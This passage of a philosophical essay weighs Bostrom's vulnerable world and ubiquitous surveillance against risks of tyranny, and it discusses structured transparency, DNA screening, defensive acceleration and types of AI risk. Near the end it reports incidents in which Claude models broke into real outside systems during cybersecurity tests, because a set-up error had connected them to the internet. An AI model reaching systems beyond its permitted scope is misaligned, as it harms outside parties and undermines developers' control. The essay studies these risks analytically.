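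### Domination without interference

Suppose that the system runs for a century without misuse, and officials switch on the cameras in people's homes only with a proper warrant. The objection from risk would then have proved a false alarm, but some philosophers would say that people had been less free the whole time.

Philip Pettit gave the best-known version of this view in *Republicanism* (1997). He defines freedom as the absence of domination, and one person dominates another by having the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give the slave an order or hit him, but he could whenever he liked, so the slave has to stay on his good side. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree even though nobody interferes with him, which is hard to explain if freedom is just the absence of interference.

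Pettit's view helps with the case of the woman whom the state watches in secret and who goes on voting, praying and speaking exactly as before. It was hard to tell from Rawls's list whether she had lost a basic liberty. For Pettit, she has lost freedom if officials can watch her whenever they like, and she would have lost it even if they had never looked.

Pettit's definition covers only the power to interfere arbitrarily, so a state can interfere without dominating if the people subject to its power control how it uses that power, through elections, courts and real opportunities to challenge decisions. The domination argument therefore does not rule out all surveillance, but it does rule out the kind that Snowden described, because officials who are restrained only by their own policy can change the policy. A warrant from an independent judge is a better protection, provided that the cameras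 cannot work without it. If an official can switch on a camera first and ask the judge afterwards, everyone in the house still depends on the official's good character.

Critics of Pettit, among them Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that a power to interfere reduces people's freedom only to the extent that somebody is likely to use it. If they are right, the argument from domination reduces to the argument from risk. But their reply doesn't rule out harm from a power that nobody misuses. People who know that an official could listen may flatter officials and avoid certain subjects, just as a slave flatters even a kind master, and this makes their lives worse every day.

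The plague-maker dominates people too, which is a harder problem for opponents of surveillance. Pettit worries about private power as well as state power, and a student who could kill millions with equipment from a garage has as much arbitrary power over his neighbours as any king. In a world of easy nukes, everyone would live at the mercy of everyone else, even in a year without any explosions. A Panopticon would remove that private domination but might replace it with domination by the state. In such a world, the republican view therefore favours monitoring that citizens really control, if anyone can design it, over leaving citizens unmonitored.

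### Tyranny that never ends

Most tyrannies have ended. The economist Bryan Caplan asked why in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Nazi Germany was defeated in war. The Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors did not want to keep up the same level of terror. Caplan also thought that contact with freer and richer countries weakened these regimes by showing officials and ordinary people that there was a better way to live.

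Caplan argued that technology and politics could remove each of these weaknesses. Better surveillance would make it easier to find dissidents. Screening people for loyalty could keep reformers out of the leadership, and medicine that greatly extended life could postpone the succession. A world government would leave no foreign armies to defeat the regime and no freer countries to compare it with. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand.

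That figure is a guess. No totalitarian state has come close to lasting a thousand years, so permanent tyranny is about as speculative as a black ball. North Korea somewhat supports Caplan's concern, because the Kim family has passed power from father to son twice without loosening control much. But it has richer neighbours, and it has to work hard to hide their wealth from its people.

Caplan's worry is especially awkward for Bostrom, whose proposal combines ubiquitous surveillance, which would weaken internal resistance, with strong global governance, which could remove external competition. Bostrom acknowledges that if a pernicious ideology or a special interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", since the regime might never permit the experiments that would reveal something better. However, close cooperation between states on a few dangers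 would satisfy him without a single world government, and it would leave countries with different political systems to compare.

The philosopher Toby Ord counts this kind of outcome as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, report that his definition covers permanent dystopias as well as extinction and unrecoverable collapse. They object that nobody can call a future dystopian without first deciding what is valuable, whereas almost everyone can agree that extinction is bad. For example, Ord warns of a society whose ideology leads it to give up further technological progress, but some people might be happy to live there. The objection is weaker for a regime that tortures dissidents and records every conversation, because liberals, at least, can recognize it as a dystopia without settling what the best future looks like.

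### Whether a careful system would prevent a worse one

Bostrom has three replies. First, good design could make a system hard to misuse, though this depends on technical safeguards that nobody has yet tried on this scale. Second, building a system may not increase the risk of totalitarianism, because a government that builds one carefully "at a time of comparative calm" may pre-empt a more dangerous project that frightened people would otherwise start during a crisis. Third, even if the risk does increase, the protection may be worth it.

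The pre-emption reply plausibly assumes that legislators are unlikely to design good safeguards when they act quickly and the public is grieving. Cremer and Kemp note that the United States adopted the Patriot Act only 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the Act allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without criminal prosecution. After a plague that killed millions, legislators might act even faster.

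But building a careful system in advance pre-empts a worse one only if it stays careful when the crisis comes. A government that would have built a bad system in a panic would instead inherit a good one, along with the power to change its rules. Removing a safeguard is usually quicker than building a network of cameras, and Snowden predicted that a leader would cite a crisis to justify removing the safeguards. So the careful system could prevent the worse one, or it could give a panicked government a surveillance system that would otherwise have taken several years to build. Which outcome is more likely depends mainly on whether the safeguards are physical obstacles or only rules. A government can repeal a law quickly, but adding microphones to a system built without them would take longer.

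Cremer and Kemp are pessimistic about how governments behave in emergencies. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' use of emergency powers to reassert their authority, and they say that such powers helped to bring down both the Roman Republic and the Weimar Republic. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where executives used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers controlled for the size and severity of the disaster. (This is a correlation, and badly run governments may both use more emergency powers and handle floods worse.)

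Cremer and Kemp's best example is nuclear weapons, because it involves an actual threat to civilization. The United States responded to the threat of sudden war by giving the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. It also built up military secrecy that Cremer and Kemp think did little to stop the spread of the weapons. They conclude that the country became less open and democratic without necessarily becoming safer. This shows that a democracy may respond to an existential danger by concentrating power. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the turnkey objection, since the United States went on holding elections and no president has used the nuclear arsenal to rule Americans by force. Surveillance, though, is much better suited than nuclear weapons to controlling a country's own citizens.

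Bostrom's reply also depends heavily on the word "well-intentioned". Sanchez's list of people who might misuse the cameras includes the malicious, the panicked and those with "a misguided confidence in their own ability to secretly judge the public good". People in this last group would pass any test of intentions. A citizen deciding whether to support a project has to judge whether its builders are careful, but the builders of a bad system would also describe themselves as careful.

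### Who declares the danger

A would-be tyrant needs a reason that the public will accept, and few could be better than preventing the end of civilization. Several critics argue that Bostrom's paper provides that reason.

Cremer and Kemp argue that Bostrom recommends extreme measures on the basis of speculative thought experiments and gives too little weight to the harm those measures could do. They call policing and surveillance his "preferred solution". They point out that he published in a policy journal, included a box of policy implications and promoted the idea in a TED talk that had over 2.5 million views. They think surveillance meant to prevent a speculative disaster could cause a real one, "entrenched authoritarianism".

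Bostrom's defenders say that this misreads him, and they are right about what he wrote. He does not assert his hypothesis, and he names despotism, intolerant majorities and the capture of a world government among the dangers. He also reaches no overall verdict on surveillance, so it is wrong to call it his "preferred solution".

The complaint about emphasis is harder to answer. According to the box of policy implications, a general defence against black balls would need ubiquitous real-time surveillance of the whole world, perhaps before anyone had invented the technology. None of the box's four points mentions tyranny. The paper discusses these dangers twelve pages later, in about a paragraph, and again in its short discussion of standby systems. A minister who read only the first page would learn why the system might be necessary without seeing any of the reasons against it.

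Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, explain how people can gain power by appealing to survival. They draw on securitization theory, which studies what happens when leaders present an issue as a threat to something's existence. If the public accepts this, leaders can justify exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not permit. Hobson and Corry think it matters who gets to speak for "humanity". They fear that, in practice, a "global security elite" would carry out existential security and strengthen the existing hierarchy between countries.

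Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat from a risk. A threat is direct and looming, like an army at the border, and it ends when the army leaves. A risk lies in the conditions that make some future harm possible, and because these never quite go away, emergency powers against a risk have no obvious end. The vulnerable world fits this description of a risk fairly well, since the danger is that someone may one day learn how to cause a catastrophe. Their argument is conceptual, however, and they don't present a case in which talk of human extinction brought an elite to power.

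The investor Peter Thiel put a similar idea in religious terms in June 2025, when Ross Douthat interviewed him for the New York Times. Thiel suggested that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk, and by promising people safety. In secular terms, this means that fear of catastrophe is the easiest route to a world government with total power. Douthat pointed out that Thiel had invested heavily in surveillance technology, including that of Palantir, the data-analysis company he co-founded, and asked whether the Antichrist might find it useful. The question is fair, because private companies can build much of the machinery for surveillance without appealing to fears of catastrophe.

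Borders adds that nobody can "regulate the regulators". He relies partly on the unproven theory that COVID-19 escaped from a government-funded laboratory, but his more general point doesn't depend on it. States have killed far more people than lone fanatics have. Cremer and Kemp similarly note that the people in armies and large technology firms who create the worst hazards often control the surveillance too. A Panopticon that covered private garages but exempted military laboratories would leave some of the world's most dangerous work unmonitored.

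A warning about extinction may be true even if it serves someone's interests. Warnings about tyranny can serve interests too, such as those of a company that doesn't want inspectors in its laboratories. Cremer and Kemp would have ordinary citizens deliberate about such proposals before governments adopt them. This would make it harder for a small group to declare an emergency alone, but citizens couldn't deliberate openly about every danger because, as Bostrom notes, some are unsafe to describe in public.

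### The break-even calculation

Bostrom's last reply is that some added risk of tyranny may be worth accepting. To see how much, suppose a surveillance system would cut the chance that a black ball devastates civilization from 10 per cent to 5. If lasting tyranny would be exactly as bad as devastation, the system is worth building only if it raises the chance of lasting tyranny by less than 5 percentage points.

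An added risk of 5 percentage points over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year. Political scientists cannot estimate the chance of a dictatorship nearly that precisely.

The two outcomes may not be equally bad, though. Humanity could recover from a disaster at Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which is well below extinction. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and the population had largely recovered by some time in the sixteenth. A tyranny that never ended would allow no recovery. If it were ten times as bad as devastation, the system could add only half a percentage point to the risk of tyranny, or about 1 in 20,000 a year, before it did more harm than good.

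Refusing to build the system also carries a risk of tyranny, which is the basis of the pre-emption reply. In the optimistic version of the easy-nukes story, the survivors live with constant police raids and summary executions. Suppose 40 per cent of devastated worlds would end up under a lasting tyranny. The risk of tyranny following devastation is then 4 per cent without the system (40 per cent of 10) and 2 per cent with it (40 per cent of 5). By preventing some disasters, the system would therefore reduce this risk by 2 percentage points.

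The table shows how much new risk the system could create before it stopped being worthwhile. It assumes that when devastation leads to tyranny, the total badness is the sum of the two.

| Lasting tyranny compared with devastation | Break-even if refusing to build carries no risk of tyranny | Break-even if building also removes 2 points of that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 10 points | 12 points |
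| Equally bad | 5 points | 7 points |
| 10 times as bad | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 times as bad | 0.05 points | 2.05 points |

In the bottom row, the deaths the system prevents hardly affect the answer. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is vastly worse than anything else should ask whether building the system makes that tyranny more or less likely. The answer could favour building it, which many people who fear tyranny might not expect.

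However, the 2 points depend on the assumption, which favours Bostrom, that a devastated world with a surveillance system is no more likely to become a tyranny than one without. If the system survived the disaster, a frightened government could use it at once. If this raised the chance of lasting tyranny after a disaster from 40 to 80 per cent, the path through devastation would contribute 4 points with the system (80 per cent of 5), the same as without it. The benefit of pre-emption would disappear, and the first column would apply again.

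The risk of extinction, by contrast, raises the break-even. Bostrom's threshold is a minimum, and some black balls might kill everybody. Suppose that one devastation in ten did, and that a recoverable disaster scores 1 for badness, permanent tyranny 10 and extinction 20. The average devastation would then score 2.9, and the break-even in the first column would rise from 0.5 points to about 1.5. A person who worries mainly about extinction can therefore accept much more political risk than one who worries about a bad but survivable plague.

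Cremer and Kemp warn against this kind of arithmetic, arguing that when nobody knows the probabilities, numbers give a false sense of certainty and make personal values look objective. That is a good reason not to base decisions on the table, but it can still be used to work out what someone must believe to hold a given position. A person who thinks permanent tyranny is ten times as bad as devastation, gives little credit to pre-emption and still supports a Panopticon must believe that the system would add less than half a percentage point to the risk of tyranny. It is hard to see what evidence could support such confidence.

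### Why a Rawlsian may reject the sum

For a follower of Rawls, both sides of the calculation concern liberty, because people lose their liberties whether a plague kills them or a tyranny rules them. Porter and Gibbons accordingly count both extinction and an inescapable dystopia as existential catastrophes. This case therefore doesn't fit the usual dispute between safety and freedom well.

Rawls denied that liberty is a quantity to maximize, so a Rawlsian should not choose an option just because it preserves more expected liberty. The break-even calculation is a longer version of the *Dennis* formula, which Rawls rejected. It can come out against surveillance as well as for it, but either way people's basic liberties would depend on somebody's estimates.

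Maximin doesn't settle the matter either, because people behind the veil of ignorance could reasonably disagree about whether permanent tyranny or extinction is harder to accept.

A Rawlsian could instead distinguish the two options by what the state does in each. A government that builds a Panopticon restricts liberties now, so it has to meet Rawls's demand for evidence that serious damage is reasonably certain or imminent. A government that declines to build one restricts nobody, so the burden of proof is on the builder, and citizens don't have to prove that a tyrant is coming. This argument is less decisive than it looks, because governments also have a duty to protect people from murder, and respecting the burden of proof would not help the victims of a plague.

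Rawlsians also have a reason to prefer mistakes that citizens can correct. If a society monitors too little and suffers a terrible but survivable attack, the survivors can still vote for stricter laws, but a society that loses its political liberties by monitoring too much also loses the means of changing course. Extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake, so the argument is stronger against a Panopticon meant to prevent recoverable disasters than against one that is the only defence against extinction.

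It would be absurd to ignore probabilities completely. If a plague that would kill everyone were almost certain, and the system to prevent it added a one-in-a-billion chance of tyranny, a Rawlsian who refused the system would be sacrificing everyone's liberties to protect those liberties from a tiny risk. But in less extreme cases the Rawlsian would look at the system's design before asking how likely a tyrant is. A network that a president could switch on alone would be unacceptable, however trustworthy the current president was. A network that needed the separate consent of a court, the legislature and an independent body, and that physically could not record a private conversation, would be much less useful to a tyrant.

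## Alternatives: monitoring with built-in limits, and defence without mass monitoring

Engineers have already built small systems that no operator can run alone and that reveal very little about the people they check. If surveillance could work this way, a society might catch someone making a plague without giving a future president much to abuse. Other critics of the Panopticon would rather work on vaccines, clean air and secure software, so that an attack does less damage even if nobody detects it in advance. Supporters of either approach deny that a society must choose between ubiquitous surveillance and catastrophe.

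### Structured transparency

A sniffer dog can show that a bag contains no explosives without revealing anything else about it, whereas a guard who opens the bag also sees the owner's letters and medicines. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) uses the dog to illustrate structured transparency, which means designing an information system so that each party learns only what it needs for a legitimate purpose. A supervisor could watch the guard, but would also see the letters, and somebody would then have to watch the supervisor. Trask and colleagues hope cryptography can remove the need for this chain of watchers by letting an auditor check, without looking in the bag, that the guard followed the rules.

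They divide the task into five parts:

- Input privacy: the people who process the information cannot see it.
- Output privacy: the people who receive the result cannot work backwards from it to the information.
- Input verification: recipients can check that the information came from the right source.
- Output verification: recipients can check that the processing followed the agreed rules.
- Flow governance: everyone with a stake in the information has guarantees about who can change the system.

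Privacy and verification can conflict. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), which applies the same five parts to AI, points out that people who receive a heavily protected answer still need a way to know it is true.

Bostrom's version for surveillance also requires permission from several independent parties before the system can operate. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is very effective and still "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

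### A search that reveals only a match

The best worked example comes from biology. Some companies make DNA to order, and a customer could order the pieces of a dangerous virus. Checking every order against a list of hazards would help, but the orders contain trade secrets, and the list itself could be useful to an attacker. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe a free system called SecureDNA that keeps both secret. It works roughly as follows:

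1. Software at the DNA company cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 DNA letters long.
2. The software disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to several key-holders. Each key-holder runs a server with one share of a secret key.
3. The servers apply their shares to the disguised piece. In the example that Baum and colleagues give, there are five servers and any three are enough.
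4. The company's software removes the disguise, which leaves a scrambled code that depends on both the piece and the key.
5. The software sends this code to a database of hazards scrambled with the same key. If two codes match, the company learns that the order contains a listed hazard and can refuse it.

The key matters because the pieces are so short. There are only about 10<sup>18</sup> possible sequences of 30 letters, so with an ordinary scrambling method, someone could try them one after another until one matched. With SecureDNA, every guess has to go through three servers, which limit how many requests they answer.

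| Party | What it learns | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| DNA company | The order, which it has to know anyway, and any match | The rest of the hazard list |
| Key-holders | Nothing about the order's content | The order, the hazards and the result |
| Database operator | The order's length, any match, and possibly whether it shares pieces with other orders | The DNA sequence and the hazards themselves |

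Baum and colleagues ran the system on 67 million letters of DNA that customers had ordered from companies in the United States, Europe and China. It would have refused about 0.4 per cent of the genes, and every refused gene was closely related to a listed hazard. Laboratories with permission to work on such pathogens could still get their DNA by showing a digital certificate. The trial used ordinary orders, so it is good evidence that the system would rarely bother innocent customers, but it doesn't show how well the system would stop a determined attacker.

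In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) later reported a flaw in how the servers checked who was contacting them. It could have helped an attacker get around the limits on requests, and a later version of the software fixed it. The researchers did not break the core cryptography, which already had a rigorous mathematical proof, but a proof about one component doesn't guarantee the security of the whole system. The SecureDNA team also told them that the system relied partly on monitoring for suspicious behaviour, using code the researchers had not seen, so outsiders cannot fully check its defences.

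An attacker could also avoid SecureDNA. Sherman and colleagues reported that no law required screening and anyone could buy a DNA synthesizer for less than $50,000 or use a company that didn't screen. According to Baum and colleagues, members of an industry group voluntarily screen an estimated 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis.

### What the cryptography cannot guarantee

A system like this can give strong guarantees about who sees what. It gives much weaker ones about what people use it for.

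Whoever writes the list decides what everyone's orders are searched for. SecureDNA's list contains pathogens and toxins, but the same method could find sentences from a banned pamphlet in people's private messages. Because the list is secret, citizens could not check that it contained only weapons. An independent panel could approve every entry, but its members would also have to keep the list secret. Trask and colleagues admit that their tools are "morally agnostic" and say that one must always ask for whom a flow of information is ideal.

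Dividing the key helps only if the key-holders are independent. Suppose the system changes the key every fortnight, and each of five key-holders has a 1 per cent chance of falling under an attacker's control in that time. If these risks are independent, the chance of losing three key-holders in the same fortnight is about 1 in 100,000. But if all five are in one country, and there is a 1 per cent chance that its government orders them to cooperate, the risk is a thousand times as high. Choosing key-holders in rival countries would reduce that risk, but rivals might also refuse to cooperate in a real emergency.

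Someone can also change the rules later. Sherman and colleagues note that a single foundation creates SecureDNA's key, issues its certificates and releases its software updates. So although several parties share the power to run a search, the foundation has most of the power to redesign the system. Key-holders could insist on approving each update. Even then, a parliament could replace the system with one that had no key-holders, and cryptography can't stop a government from using microphones to monitor people outside the system.

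Requiring permission from several parties also makes a system less reliable. If each of the five servers is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, a search that needs any three fails about once in 100,000 attempts, and a search that needs all five fails about 5 per cent of the time. These failures matter less for a DNA company, which can hold an order until the servers respond, than for police trying to stop an attack that has already begun. Even the three-of-five rule would fail too often for the most demanding version of Bostrom's problem, which allows only one miss in about 800,000.

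### Citizens as key-holders

SecureDNA works because people can list the hazards in advance. Nobody can list everything a person might do in a kitchen while preparing an attack, so a freedom tag would need software that interprets what it records. Trask and colleagues say that encrypted computation could in theory do any such analysis without showing anyone the recording, though some methods require a lot of computing power. Somebody would still have to view the scenes the software flagged as suspicious. If it flagged one person in 10,000 each day in a country of 60 million, reviewers would see 6,000 private scenes a day, nearly all of them innocent.

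Bostrom's panel of 100 random citizens would help here, because no official could open a feed unless at least ten of them voted to investigate after seeing an anonymized clip. If each viewer had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person, the panel would forward only about 170 of the 6,000 innocent clips, or about 3 per cent.

The panel protects unpopular people much less well. If 20 per cent of the public would vote to investigate anyone who prayed in a certain way, more than 99 per cent of clips of such prayer would reach the authorities. Requiring 50 votes would solve this problem, but a real plot that only 30 per cent of people could recognize would then almost never reach the authorities. The panel also exposes each scene to 100 strangers instead of one officer, and blurring a face may not hide someone's identity from a neighbour who recognizes their kitchen. With 6,000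 clips a day, every citizen would have to watch about one every 100 days.

Nielsen asks more broadly whether anyone could design surveillance that increases liberty, a goal he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". He uses "provably" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where they apply and real-world safeguards elsewhere. "Beneficial" means that people would keep their freedoms, many kinds of privacy and the ability to do most science, while the system detected and suppressed catastrophic risks.

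He is hopeful for two reasons. First, Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen, yet companies like Apple seem to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. Second, past surveillance agencies have mostly served the regime, with little outside oversight or competition, so designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements. The Apple comparison is limited because Apple cannot imprison anyone and operates under laws that a tyrant could change.

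Nielsen's proposal is also in tension with his account of past abuses. He prefers surveillance to safety rules for AI partly because surveillance is more naturally a monopoly, but he blames those abuses partly on a lack of competition. Perhaps several rival bodies could oversee a single system. He offers no design, and he is "extremely uneasy" about how technological solutions of this kind transfer power to the people who build them.

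### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would direct technical skill towards protection. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that some technologies reduce the harm done by others, and that companies pursuing profit will not develop enough of these protective technologies without deliberate effort. He called his programme "d/acc". According to Unchained, the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, and Buterin objected to plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it wisely. Bitcoinist reported that in January 2025 he added legal liability and regulation to the programme and warned that superintelligent AI could arrive in as little as five years.

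His latest essay applies the same objection to AI companies. The blogger Scott Alexander defended a "plan C", in which safety-minded companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as possible and use the lead to make it safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argues that this is much the same as openly racing to dominate, because in both cases a group that considers itself good tries to be first. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he also worries that several companies following the plan would each see the others as a threat. Plan C closely resembles Bostrom's pre-emption argument and has the same weakness, because careless builders also believe they are careful.

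Buterin's alternative combines public access to AI models with widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also wants to split model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Presumably this would stop any company from running a model alone, much as no single key-holder can run a SecureDNA search. He says he has only medium confidence in his views. The main difficulty is that public models help attackers as well as defenders, so the plan works only where defence can keep up with attack.

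### Clean air, vaccines and patches

People can defend against a pandemic surprisingly well if they prepare. Suppose that each person infected with a new virus would normally infect three others. A standard epidemic model predicts that about 94 per cent of people would eventually catch it if nobody changed their behaviour. If filters in offices, schools and trains halved transmission, the figure would fall to about 58 per cent. If filters cut transmission by 40 per cent and a vaccine cut what remained by half, each case would cause 0.9 new ones and the outbreak would die out, although neither measure would be enough alone.

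Filters also allow more time to develop and distribute vaccines. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months to reach the public after scientists published the virus's genome. Suppose a future vaccine took only 100 days, and an attack began with 100 infections. If cases doubled every four days, the virus could infect more than 3 billion people before the vaccine was ready. If clean air lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, there would be about 3,200 cases by then.

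Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, compare the human body to computer code, since attackers can exploit vulnerabilities in both. But software is easier to repair, because a company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, whereas people have to be vaccinated one by one. Attackers can still learn from a patch where the flaw was, and anyone who installs it late is exposed. Smith and Naam infer from recent cyberattacks that plenty of people would ask AI for deadly pathogens. This is weak evidence, because many hackers want money. Bostrom himself thinks that far fewer people would be willing to use nuclear weapons than to hack.

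Somebody also has to pay for the filters. A café owner who installs them protects her customers' families and colleagues, but they don't pay her. Nielsen says neither Bostrom nor Buterin solves this problem, and suggests new financial instruments or taxes on technologies that endanger others.

### Whether faster progress is safer

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok goes further and argues that broad, rapid progress itself reduces the danger. He grants that Bostrom's urn may contain black balls, but supposes that it also contains an antidote to each, as vaccines may be to engineered viruses. The danger then depends on the order in which people draw the black balls and their antidotes.

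His argument for breadth is correct but weaker than it sounds. If the urn holds 100 balls and people draw them one at a time, a given black ball has a 50 per cent chance of coming out before its antidote. If they draw ten at a time, the two sometimes come out together, and the chance falls to about 45 per cent. They would have to draw 50 at a time to reduce it to about 25 per cent.

Speed could help more, by shortening the period between a weapon and its antidote. If the chance of a catastrophic attack is 5 per cent a year, the risk is 40 per cent over a ten-year gap and 23 per cent over a five-year gap. But faster research shortens only the time needed for invention. If factories and clinics needed eight of the ten years to produce and distribute the antidote, doubling the speed of research would cut the gap only to nine years and the risk to 37 per cent. Tabarrok would reply that a real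 antidote has to be cheap enough to compete with the weapon, such as a $1 vaccine against a virus that costs $5 per infection. That makes his assumption more demanding. He supports it partly by noting that harmless inventions greatly outnumber dangerous ones, but a million harmless inventions could still include no defence against a particular virus.

Tabarrok is more persuasive about the risks of a global surveillance state. Its rulers would need to stay in power to do their job, so they would want the most dangerous weapons for themselves. Bostrom mentions that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons in case a state tried to break out. The rulers would also have a reason to suppress inventions that could enrich their rivals, including some that might be antidotes. And a government that has the power to solve a problem may not use it. Many governments, for example, pay for farm subsidies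 that damage the environment, though they could stop at any time. These points count most strongly against a single world state, and Tabarrok accepts that narrower international policing of the most dangerous technologies could reduce risk.

Even narrow restrictions can fail, though. Bostrom wants to discourage the laser enrichment of uranium. Tabarrok thinks that if governments banned it, companies interested in nuclear power would obey but North Korea would not, so the ban might mainly slow peaceful uses.

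### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument against "nonproliferation", meaning policies that try to limit who has powerful AI. Such policies become harder to enforce as models become cheaper to build, and they leave society dependent on a few companies whose mistakes would affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source.

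Their best example is a fraudulent email. An AI model asked to write a persuasive message often has no way to distinguish a marketer from a thief. The email provider can see that a message with a suspicious link went to a million people, so it is better placed to stop the fraud. Restricting the model would burden honest users and do little to stop thieves who have access to another model.

This kind of defence improves through experience, because each failed or successful fraud helps engineers block the next. It is less reassuring against a pathogen that could kill a billion people on its first release. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change society over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. Buterin describes a rival view that AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. If that is right, there may not be time to install many air filters,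 but building a trustworthy Panopticon would take even longer.

### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom supports many of these measures, including better air filters, outbreak monitoring and closer tracking of biological equipment. He warns that they cover "only special subsets of scenarios" and may work only for a while. Air filters, for example, would do nothing against easy nukes. Tabarrok suggests blast-resistant buildings, or living so far apart that no bomb could kill many people. But moving everyone out of cities would itself change civilization drastically.

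Even against a plague, combined defences might not be enough. Suppose that DNA screening stopped nine in ten attackers and that filters and vaccines contained nine in ten of the remaining attacks. Only one attempt in 100 would cause a pandemic, but 80 attempts would still carry a 55 per cent chance of at least one pandemic. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require defences that let through only about one attempt in 8,000.

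Bostrom expects little warning, which is a good reason to install defences early, but the same reason applies equally to surveillance. The defences are easier to justify in advance because air filters also reduce ordinary colds and software patches also stop ordinary theft. A Panopticon would have everyday uses too, mainly against crime, but those uses would make it convenient for a tyrant.

### The remaining costs to liberty

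DNA screening reduces customers' anonymity and gives officials a say in which scientists may work with dangerous sequences. An official could use that power to block a critic's research, so scientists need a right to appeal refusals. But screening barely affects anyone's religion, politics or private conversations, and a strict liberal could probably accept it as regulation of a dangerous activity.

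Encrypted surveillance of homes is much harder to accept. The key-holders make abuse less likely, but the microphone is still there even with perfect cryptography. A woman who criticizes the government in her kitchen doesn't know whether a hundred strangers will hear her.

Clean air costs money and requires building regulations, but it doesn't restrict any basic liberty on Rawls's list. Neither does voluntary vaccination, though compulsory vaccination would affect the integrity of the person. Automatic software updates are mostly harmless, but a company that can change every phone overnight could also install spyware on a government's orders. Users would be safer if independent groups could inspect each update first.

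Slowing dangerous research restricts scientists' freedom to investigate and publish, and the restriction grows as more research is classed as dangerous. Open access to AI avoids that restriction but exposes people, including those who never agreed to the risk, to whatever others do with the models. If imposing a risk on someone already makes them less free, as some think, open access also reduces liberty.

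## Whether AI makes the world vulnerable, and what would have to be monitored

A freedom tag could stop an AI disaster only if a citizen were preparing it. AI might also cause a disaster because rival companies hurried, or because nobody understood what a model would do. These dangers belong to different types in Bostrom's classification, and the argument for watching everyone is much weaker for some than for others.

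### Misuse, races and accidents

Someone who uses an AI model to make a pathogen, or to shut down a country's hospitals, is a Type-1 danger. There is a person for the police to catch, and perhaps suspicious behaviour for them to notice.

A race between developers is a Type-2a danger. In a note, Bostrom describes a leading developer that must either launch its AI before it is safe or lose its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems to be under this pressure. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as the company's first release since it called for "pacing the frontier". Seven weeks later, Anthropic released another model, Claude Fable 5.2. A company can call for everyone to slow down without promising to slow down alone, and one that slowed down alone might lose the lead to its competitors.

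Bostrom recognises that cameras around citizens' necks would not change those incentives, but he allows that better surveillance might make arms-reduction treaties easier to verify. For AI, verification would mean inspecting data centres rather than monitoring people's private lives.

An AI accident that no developer foresaw is a Type-0 danger. But if a company skipped a test because a rival was close behind, the resulting disaster is Type-2a, even though nobody wanted it. Many AI accidents would probably be hard to classify for this reason.

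Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes some small accidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives such incidents as a reason for raising the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". A freedom tag would not have recorded any of these break-ins, because they happened on servers.

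The case for ubiquitous surveillance therefore rests almost entirely on misuse. The coercive criminal enterprise that Bostrom imagines is a possible exception, and AI could make it easier to run. Only a few companies can train a leading model today, but the types could merge if anyone could build a dangerous one on a home computer, because a single reckless hobbyist could then cause the accident.

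### What AI adds to a would-be plague-maker

The best experiment on whether AI helps beginners took place in a real laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

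Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three steps. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

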